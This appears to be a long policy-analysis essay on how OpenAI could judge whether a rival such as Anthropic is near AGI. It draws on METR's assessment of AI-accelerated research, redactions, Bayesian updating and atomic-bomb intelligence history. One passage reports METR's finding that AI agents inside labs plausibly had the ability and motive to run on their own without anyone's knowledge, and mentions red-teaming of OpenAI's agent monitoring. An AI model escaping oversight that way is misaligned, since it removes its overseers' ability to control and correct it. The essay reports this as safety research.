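Informal Slack polls gave a much larger number. Staff voted by emoji, and on average they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because individual productivity differs from the productivity of the whole company.

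Twelve times and twice may still be compatible. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, works through the arithmetic. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let *a* be the old growth rate of the methods and *c* that of compute. If compute keeps growing at *c*, doubling the total requires the methods to improve at a rate of

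2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

This is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old rate. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 times, which matches the formula if compute previously contributed between 50% and 100% as much as the methods did. She widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody is sure how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.

Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and the computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that weights labour and experiments equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experiments. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup they need keeps growing. Cotra estimates that today they would need to work roughly 10 times as fast.

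The agreement between 10 and 12 is suggestive, but it depends heavily on the equal weighting of labour and experiments. If labour mattered more, a smaller speed-up in researchers' work would explain the same progress, and the poll result would look too high. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Her calculation does explain why a researcher who finishes coding in an afternoon may still make the company only a little faster, because the next step is often to wait for a training run.

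Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous, so Anthropic's pace could double even if its models fell well short of AGI.

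### What a judge would need to see

METR's report has a table that divides the important evidence METR saw into what it could and could not discuss in public. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the items METR could not discuss. These are close to what someone judging whether a rival is near AGI would most want to see. The table below lists five kinds of inside information that bear on the trigger, what METR saw of each, and what reached the public.

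| Inside information | Use to a judge | What METR saw | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of internal models | The rival's present ability, which its last release may understate | Benchmark and AECI scores, with sample tasks | The AECI trend, including unreleased models |
| Training measurements | An early sign that the pace has changed | Measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and past gains in efficiency | METR's overall judgment, without the main figures |
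| Use of computing power | A way to tell better methods from bigger budgets | Training compute in many areas, and spending on agents | The conclusion that compute did not cause the speed-up |
| Planned runs | What the rival will have within two years | Forecasts of a future model's measurements | No forecasts |
| Likely bottlenecks | Whether the pace can last | Internal analysis and interviews | The conclusion that METR saw no significant bottleneck for 12 months |

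The lower rows matter most for OpenAI's clause, which is about the next two years, but METR's evidence was thinnest there. A forecast of one future model's measurements is useful, but a judge would also want to know when the rival's next large training runs start, how big they are, and what the rival expects from them. A rival could easily train several generations of models in that time, since Anthropic finished three in the four months to October.

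METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data. It found no evidence that any of them would stop progress in the next 12 months, half the Charter's window. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result. A judge who had seen only the first month's data might have reached the opposite conclusion. If a rival offered a one-week visit before OpenAI decided whether to stand down, that would probably be enough time to get reliable scores for the rival's internal models, but not a reliable analysis of bottlenecks.

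A judge would need two kinds of evidence that are missing from METR's list because METR didn't need them to answer its own question. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks, but most jobs are not well specified, so the judge would have to try the rival's best internal models on ordinary work lasting weeks. To know who was ahead, the judge would also need the same information about OpenAI, measured in the same way.

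### Why Anthropic would not show this to a competitor

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not overrule them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. The redactions left readers without most of the key evidence, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

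OpenAI is one of those other AI developers. The stop-and-assist clause makes it the judge of whether a rival is closer to AGI, and the best evidence of a rival's lead is often a description of how the rival got it. Suppose Anthropic had found a training method that halved the computing power a model needs. Showing OpenAI the method would be excellent proof that Anthropic was ahead, but OpenAI could then adopt the method. If that let OpenAI catch up, Anthropic would have lost its lead and would no longer be on course to reach AGI "before we do", so OpenAI would owe it no help.

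OpenAI's good faith doesn't solve this, because its researchers can't forget a method once they understand it. Sharing the evidence would do little harm after OpenAI had stopped competing, but OpenAI needs it to decide whether to stop. An intermediary could solve this by seeing everything and passing on only its conclusions, and METR came close to doing that here. But OpenAI would then have to make a very large decision without seeing the evidence behind those conclusions.

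Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a trade-off, and said that he thought Anthropic had made the right call and that the company was still assessing it.

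Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having any report. He also suggested that Congress follow the journalist Kelsey Piper's advice and subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Brinsa objects more strongly, arguing that METR controlled its methods and conclusions but Anthropic controlled the evidence. He also argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight could work only during the delay before the public hears of an advance.

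McCandlish's argument is good for methods but weaker for results, because a competitor learns little about how to train a model from a single figure for the pace of progress or from the share of computing power used for safety. Outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic kept to that distinction, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic also had a strong commercial motive that month, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Under OpenAI's clause, both motives give a rival with a real lead a reason to hide it from the one company that has promised to act on it.

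### The dispute over Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has had to make a judgment similar to the one in the Charter, but about itself and with all the data. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it reached before AI contributed much to its research, and AI plausibly explains the change.

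METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions METR thought were badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It asked Anthropic to report leading indicators, which would give earlier warning of a change.

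In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

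METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

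In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the filing did not designate any current model as having met it. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might not recognise a future one in time. On 6 November Cotra argued, from METR's public report and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold.

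Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two documents are consistent. One concerns a single model, and the other rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows for either, since it counts both the progress the company expects and the progress it observes.

In August, Anthropic and METR had the same figures and disagreed mostly about what to call 1.97, a number slightly below 2. The uncertainty ran from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have determined by measurement whether Anthropic was above or below 2. A judge applying the Charter would face the same difficulty with a rival whose chance of AGI within two years was estimated at 48%. Announcing that the trigger "has not been met" would be accurate but would mislead almost everyone who heard it. The judge would inform them better by giving the estimate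 and its range, along with a rule, chosen beforehand, for cases too close to call.

Part of the disagreement was about which earlier period to use as the baseline. The policy compares the present with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had once moved faster than its average for those months, the same current pace would count as less than a doubling. METR also wondered whether the early rate was unusually low. The parties could have avoided this part of the dispute by agreeing on the reference period before anyone saw the results, and a judge under the Charter could do the same.

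With full access, METR's team still disagreed about the size of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it AI had caused. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands relative to the policy, which readers could compare with METR's account.

### The question METR left open

METR did not estimate the probability that Anthropic will build AGI, within two years or at all. It chose its questions to help the public assess the risk of losing control of AI, and for that purpose the pace of improvement matters a great deal. But turning a faster pace into a date for AGI requires an estimate of the remaining distance, which METR did not attempt. It also published no forecasts for future models, and it was unsure how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to broader ones.

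The assessment also covered only one company, whereas METR had worked with several earlier in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the four-week pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR could use the most capable internal models at all four companies and learned how the companies used them in-house. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, and concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to do so on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents.

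A judge comparing rivals would need both that breadth and the depth of the Anthropic assessment. In the pilot, four competitors admitted the same outsider in the same month and let it use their best models. There was also far less secrecy. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. But METR was asking about a danger they all face, and the companies may be much less open with an assessor who asks which of them is ahead.

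## From evidence to a probability

The Charter's trigger is a probability, so a judge has to turn evidence like METR's into a percentage. The usual way is to start from a forecast that predates the evidence, then adjust it by how much more likely the evidence would be if the rival were close to AGI than if it were not. The example below takes Anthropic as the rival and uses illustrative numbers, because forecasters do not seem to have published a two-year probability of AGI for any named company.

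### Odds and likelihood ratios

The adjustment is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and a 50% chance means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if Anthropic is close to AGI than if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

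In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that all look like Anthropic, 20 are within two years of AGI. An outside assessor finds that progress has doubled in speed at 60% of those 20 and at 20% of the other 80. That makes 12 close companies and 16 distant ones, so a company with this finding has a 12 in 28 chance of being close, or 43%. The formula gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance.

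A judge who starts at 10% needs evidence that favours closeness by 9 to 1 to reach even odds. One who starts at 20% needs 4 to 1, and one who starts at 35% needs about 1.9 to 1. Two judges can therefore agree on how strongly a report favours closeness and still disagree about whether the trigger has been met. Metaculus users' forecasts imply roughly a 30% chance that some developer passes their harder test by late 2028, so 20% for Anthropic alone is a reasonable starting probability for someone who trusts them. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would start at 10% or lower, and someone who thinks the Metaculus users are too cautious might start at 35%.

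The starting forecast dates from late October 2026, and the Metaculus users behind it knew the benchmark scores and executives' claims that were public then. A judge should adjust it only for later news, because adjusting for those scores would count the same facts twice.

### What four pieces of evidence could add

Suppose four pieces of news about Anthropic arrive after the starting forecast. The percentages in the table are guesses, and a real judge should write down their own before seeing the news.

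| News | Chance of seeing it if Anthropic is close | Chance if it isn't | Ratio alone | Ratio once the judge has the inside report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside report that progress has doubled in speed | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Log-perplexity equivalent to 0.70 on OpenAI's test | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Six-month lead on a benchmark index | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Chief executive's claim that AGI is near | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1 |

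The benchmark lead gets a low ratio because some company leads the index whether or not anyone is near AGI. The executive's claim gets a lower one because chief executives make such claims so freely. On these figures, though, silence would be quite informative. A close company's chief executive stays silent 10% of the time and a distant one's 25%, which is a ratio of 0.4, so silence should lower the odds more than a claim raises them. (Less so in practice, since a company with a real lead may have commercial or legal reasons to say nothing.)

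The log-perplexity value is weak evidence because even Pachocki does not know which new abilities to expect around 0.70. A judge who doesn't know what a model can do at 0.70 has no grounds for setting the two probabilities far apart.

The inside report is the hardest to rate, but forecasters' reactions to METR's assessment give some idea. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Five days after METR published its assessment, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. If Kokotajlo had earlier given it about a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and "probably" means 60%, then METR's assessment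 had a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for him.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the same event in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had made only minor changes after METR's report because he had already made the major ones. A move from 40% to 45% would multiply the odds by about 1.2. Zvi and Kokotajlo could both be reasoning correctly, since a report should change someone's estimate less if they already expected its conclusion.

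The redactions lower the ratio too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and evidence that fits both answers has a ratio near 1. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) listed the redactions among the report's limitations but still thought its central finding significant. The 3 in the table is probably somewhat high, especially since all these people were reacting to news about automated research, which is easier to achieve than AGI as the Charter defines it.

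### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying the four separate ratios would count some of the same evidence more than once, because the four pieces of news overlap. When Anthropic pretrains a better model, its log-perplexity falls, its benchmark scores rise and its chief executive has more reason to make bold claims. METR's estimate rises as well, since METR calculated it largely from benchmark scores. The product of the ratios, about 7.6, would raise a judge's probability from 20% to 65%, which is too high.

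To see the error in an extreme case, suppose there is a 60% chance that Anthropic has a strong new model if it is close to AGI, and a 30% chance if it isn't. With such a model, it always gets both a low log-perplexity and a high benchmark score, and without one it gets neither. Each signal alone then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, but the correct combined ratio is still 2, because the signals always occur together and the second adds no evidence.

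Real signals overlap only partly. The judge should take them one at a time and ask how much more probable each is if Anthropic is close than if it is not, given everything already learned. The ratios in the last column of the table above are adjusted for this overlap, again by guesswork, and multiply to 3.6.

| Starting chance | Ratio needed for even odds | Result if the judge multiplies all four | Result after allowing for overlap |
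|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 29% |
| 20% | 4 | 65% | 48% |
| 35% | 1.9 | 80% | 66% |

For the judge who starts at 20%, the allowance changes the answer from yes to no. Reasonable people could choose slightly higher figures for the last column and get a yes again. That judge would learn more from one new kind of evidence, such as a trial of Anthropic's internal models on messy jobs lasting weeks, than from three more benchmarks.

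The judge also has to count evidence against closeness, such as Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents lag behind benchmark trends on real research tasks. If Anthropic published a similar result, and the judge thought that result half as likely if Anthropic were close to AGI as if it were not, the 48% would fall to 31%. Anthropic has not published such figures, so the judge would have to decide how far OpenAI's experience applies to Anthropic.

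### Turning a faster pace into an arrival date

A judge can also use METR's estimate more directly, by dividing the remaining distance by the pace. If AGI was four years away at the old pace, it is 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 years away at 1.3 times that pace, 2 years away at twice the pace, and 1.3 years away at three times the pace. METR would not have been surprised by any of these multiples, so its range alone puts Anthropic on both sides of the two-year line, and its central estimate is exactly two years.

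| Distance at the old pace | At 1.3 times | At 2 times | At 3 times | Chance of arrival within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 4 years | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 6 years | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 26% |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 7% |

The last column treats METR's 1.3 and 3 as the ends of an 80% range around 2, which METR did not claim. It also assumes an 80% chance that the judge's estimate of the distance is within a factor of two of the truth, and that the errors in both the multiple and the distance follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The distance matters more than the multiple here, and nobody has measured it. Forecasts of AGI are the obvious source for an estimate, and the median for Metaculus's harder question was about four years away. But its users surely expected some acceleration already, so a judge who halved their four years would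 again count that acceleration twice.

The calculation assumes a constant pace, but there are good reasons to expect the pace to change. Rodriguez describes a feedback loop in which a model that takes over more of the research brings its successor sooner, and the successor takes over more still. If Anthropic moved at twice the old pace this year and three times the old pace next year, it would cover five years of old progress in two. If the speed-up faded after a year, it would cover only three. A company four years from AGI at the old pace would meet the trigger in the first case and fall a year of old progress short in the second. Zvi warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date dramatically.

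The part of the speed-up that comes from AI looks more likely to last than the rest, because it should grow as the models improve, while gains from hiring or a lucky discovery could run out. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. AI's contribution may also grow in a jump. Pachocki, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly as his models' mathematics did.

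Progress could also be slower, because METR's pace may not hold for badly specified work. Suppose two of the four years consist of problems that AI doesn't speed up, and that Anthropic can't work on them until it has finished the rest. Doubling the pace of the rest would cut the four years to three, and no speed-up of that work could bring the total below two.

### One rival, the field and OpenAI itself

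The chance that at least one developer builds AGI is at least as high as Anthropic's chance, and usually higher. The gap depends on how correlated the developers' successes are. Suppose Anthropic has a 43% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 33% chance. If OpenAI would succeed only in cases where Anthropic does too, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 43%. If the two never both succeed, it is 76%. Someone who treats a forecast that AGI is more likely than not within two years as a forecast about Anthropic could therefore greatly overestimate Anthropic's chance.

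Those two figures come from one report. Suppose both companies start at 20%, and METR's finding about Anthropic has a ratio of 3 for Anthropic and 2 for OpenAI. The finding raises OpenAI's chance too, because OpenAI has similar agents and chips and hires from the same pool of people. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers also supports raising it. A judge at OpenAI who counted the report only towards Anthropic would exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

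Since the clause requires the rival to come close "before we do", each piece of evidence needs a second ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI than if it isn't. The two ratios can differ a lot. A six-month benchmark lead for Anthropic is good evidence that it is ahead but hardly changes the chance that AGI is near. A simultaneous fall in log-perplexity at every developer would suggest that AGI is nearer, but not that any one developer is ahead.

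### What each mistake costs

A judge can make two mistakes. A false alarm means that OpenAI stands down for a rival that was not close. A missed trigger means that OpenAI keeps racing against one that was. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed trigger and *p* the chance that the rival is close, standing down is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

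*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

"Better than even" is the right threshold if a missed trigger and a false alarm are about equally bad. If a missed trigger is three times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should stand down at a probability of 25%, and if a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed trigger, it should wait for 75%.

The Charter's concern about a race supports a threshold below 50%, because an AI disaster could be permanent, while a company that stands down too early loses a business. Some well-placed people think such a disaster could happen very soon. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. Many false alarms would also be wrong only about the timing. If OpenAI helped a rival that built AGI after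 three years instead of two, little of that help would have been wasted.

The argument for a higher bar is that a missed trigger does only as much harm as standing down would have prevented. Suppose a false alarm does 3 units of harm, and standing down would prevent 6 by ending a race between two developers. The bar is then 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or 33%. If several other companies would keep racing, standing down might prevent only 1.5, and the bar rises to 67%. A false alarm is also hard to reverse, because researchers would have left, customers would have moved to a competitor, and OpenAI would have lost its influence on how others build AGI.

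A threshold somewhat below 50% seems right if there are only a few strong developers and the judge weighs the consequences for humanity rather than for shareholders. A threshold that low is hard to defend if there are five or more. Better than even is a fair compromise for a judge who can't estimate *F* and *M*, provided that the judge doesn't wait for 50% before doing anything. A much lower chance justifies asking the rival for information, because asking has very little downside for OpenAI.

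Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose the true chance stays at 40% all year, and the judge's monthly estimate is typically off by about 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from month to month, each estimate has a 16% chance of coming out above 50%, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the twelve will. Requiring two estimates in a row above 50% lowers the chance of a false alarm to 22%, but it delays a correct alarm by a month.

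### Two judgements about rival atomic bombs

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when they had to judge from outside whether a rival was close to an atomic bomb. The Americans overestimated Germany's progress and then underestimated the Soviet Union's.

On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, warned in a memo that Germany might be ahead. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He would probably have answered yes to OpenAI's question if it had been asked about Germany. But he had no intelligence about the German project, and inferred its progress from that of his own. He was right that German physicists understood the same physics, but at about that time Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort,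 and carried on with modest research on reactors. Inferring one AI developer's progress from another's has the same weakness, because two groups can know the same things and choose different projects.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. The lack of such signs is also evidence. If a crash programme had a 20% chance of escaping notice, and there was a 95% chance of seeing nothing when no programme existed, the likelihood ratio is about 0.2, enough to lower a 30% probability of a programme to 8%. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but would not treat that as final while "definite possibilities" remained.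 In November Samuel Goudsmit, who had examined captured German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring.

Groves had some reason to set the bar so low, since failing to detect a German bomb could have lost the Allies the war. He also wanted to continue his own project, and the remaining doubt gave him a justification.

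In the Soviet case, by contrast, the CIA's analysts underestimated the rival. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they considered a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". They gave the 1953 date again on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it in September, three days before President Truman announced the test. If asked that August whether the Soviet Union was more likely than not to succeed within two years, they would clearly have said no.

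The analysts had evidence that the answer was yes. From December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed rail cars leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. Steury reports that this much calcium could have supported production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

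But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for that. The analysts believed the surveys and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor. If a judge had given a large programme only a 5% chance because of the geology, and had thought the calcium shipments 20 times as likely with such a programme as without one, the shipments would have raised that chance to 51%. The analysts seem to have treated the geology as nearly certain, and no evidence can raise a starting chance of zero. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also set its date too late, expecting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. It too relied mainly on the uranium shortage, so its agreement that there was time added little independent support.

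The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, and so left out what the Soviets had gained from spies, from captured German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. The same June 1947 report gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit", and the Soviets tested a bomb four months before that. Other guesses were worse. Groves, who had been slow to rule out a German bomb, gave the Soviets 20 years, and Truman thought they would never match the Americans, as War on the Rocks recounts.

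Two cases are too few to show how often outside judgements fail, and they differ from AI in several ways. The Soviet Union hid its programme behind a secret police force, whereas AI developers sell their models, publish measurements and sometimes give METR access, so a judge today has much more evidence. But the analysts of 1949 knew what a finished bomb project looked like, because their own country had completed one. Nobody has built AGI, so a judge can't list the necessary materials and look for them.

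Compton's high estimate of Germany's progress also supported the faster American project he wanted, whereas a high estimate of Anthropic's progress would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with it. If OpenAI's staff favour the convenient answer, they will tend to decide that Anthropic is still years from AGI.

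## Who could be the judge, and by what procedure

OpenAI's Charter leaves the decision to OpenAI, which has managers and two boards with different duties. Outsiders could also do part of the work. The table compares the possible judges as of late 2026.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it stands to gain or lose | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Everything at OpenAI, but mostly public material about a rival | Jobs, shares and the company itself | Runs the company and can stop training at once |
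| Board of OpenAI Group PBC | What managers report | Shareholders' money, except on safety and security issues | Could order the company to stand down |
| OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | The same reports, plus a right to use OpenAI's research and staff | A stake of about a quarter of the company | Appoints the corporation's directors and can halt releases |
| Attorneys General of California and Delaware | What OpenAI tells them | No money, but jobs and tax revenue in their states | Can take OpenAI to court |
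| The rival | Everything about itself | Would lose a competitor and gain its help | None |
| An assessor such as METR | Internal records at companies that let it in | Its future access | None |
| A government institute | Models that developers submit | Its government's interests | Little, unless a law gives it more |

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's managers know the most and have the most to lose. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, left in 2024 but still held shares worth about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, which covers his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Those shares would lose much of their value if OpenAI stopped competing, and current executives would face a similar loss. OpenAI also used to have staff who worked on related questions. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell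 testified that she worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was going to dissolve the team.

The boards depend on managers for their information. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Helen Toner's account that the nonprofit's directors learned of the launch that way. Tasha McCauley, a fellow director, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, so they had a reason to describe him harshly. But applying the words "before we do" requires knowing how close OpenAI itself is to AGI, and a board can't know that if managers withhold the information.

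Most of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Directors who voted to stop competing with a rival and assist it would probably be among the first removed.

The Foundation's board looks like the better choice because its only duty is to the mission, but it has almost the same members as the corporation's board. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, Not For Private Gain counted one Foundation director who did not sit on both. On a question like this, the others would owe a duty to the mission as Foundation directors and, unless standing down counts as a safety issue, a duty to shareholders as directors of the corporation. California requires them to attend annual training on keeping these duties apart,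 which the corporation's compliance chief helps to provide.

The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and receives whatever it is told about AGI safety. The California Attorney General also gave the Foundation a year to have "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter who serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, a month before that deadline. Read literally, the requirement is for someone who was already a director in October 2025, so a newcomer would not qualify. Christiano does have the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for. Since he sees a reasonable chance of an AI disaster within six months, he would presumably worry more than most directors about failing to notice that a rival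 was close to AGI.

The Foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% of the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and a lawyer for OpenAI put it at $200 billion during the trial. It also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company's starting value was about $500 billion, so it would have to reach roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed when it decides on releases. The bias would be far stronger in a decision to stop competing, because stopping would make the warrant almost worthless.

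Even so, the Foundation is the best placed of the bodies inside OpenAI because it has a right of access to the company's work. Under California's memorandum, the corporation must give it reasonable access, free of charge, to advanced research, AI models and employees where it needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could borrow a dozen OpenAI researchers to estimate how close each rival is to AGI and compare the results with OpenAI's internal models. It would need its own staff to direct them, because part-time directors can't do this work between meetings. The committee's remit would also have to be widened to cover rivals.

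### Outside OpenAI

The Attorneys General own no shares in OpenAI, but they have limited means of investigating. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review certain transactions, such as a change of control. That power would cover a deal in which OpenAI handed itself over to a rival, but not a decision to ignore a rival that was a year from AGI. California also has an interest in OpenAI's success. The preamble to its memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy.

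A rival knows better than anyone how close it is to AGI, but it would gain a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing, and it has other reasons to exaggerate or understate its progress. It can therefore provide evidence, but its own verdict should carry little weight.

A government institute could handle secrets and might one day have the power to demand them. But the institutes that test models in Britain and the United States rely mostly on developers' cooperation, and the current American government prefers it that way. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Governments also care which country reaches AGI first, so an American institute would be unlikely to advise an American company to stand down for a Chinese one, however careful the Chinese developer was.

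An assessor such as METR has the best combination of access and independence, but no power to make OpenAI act on its findings. So an assessor can estimate the probability that a rival is close to AGI, the Foundation's board can decide how OpenAI responds, and the Attorneys General can check that the board considered the question.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

In 2019 OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and for years their partnership had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened. A great deal of money depended on the decision, and Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs something more concrete than the Charter's definition.

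In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check profits already earned, but judging whether a system could generate them requires a forecast. The test also measures the wrong thing for the Charter, because a system could earn $100 billion by doing a few kinds of work extremely well, and a developer with AGI might keep it in-house and earn nothing from it for a year.

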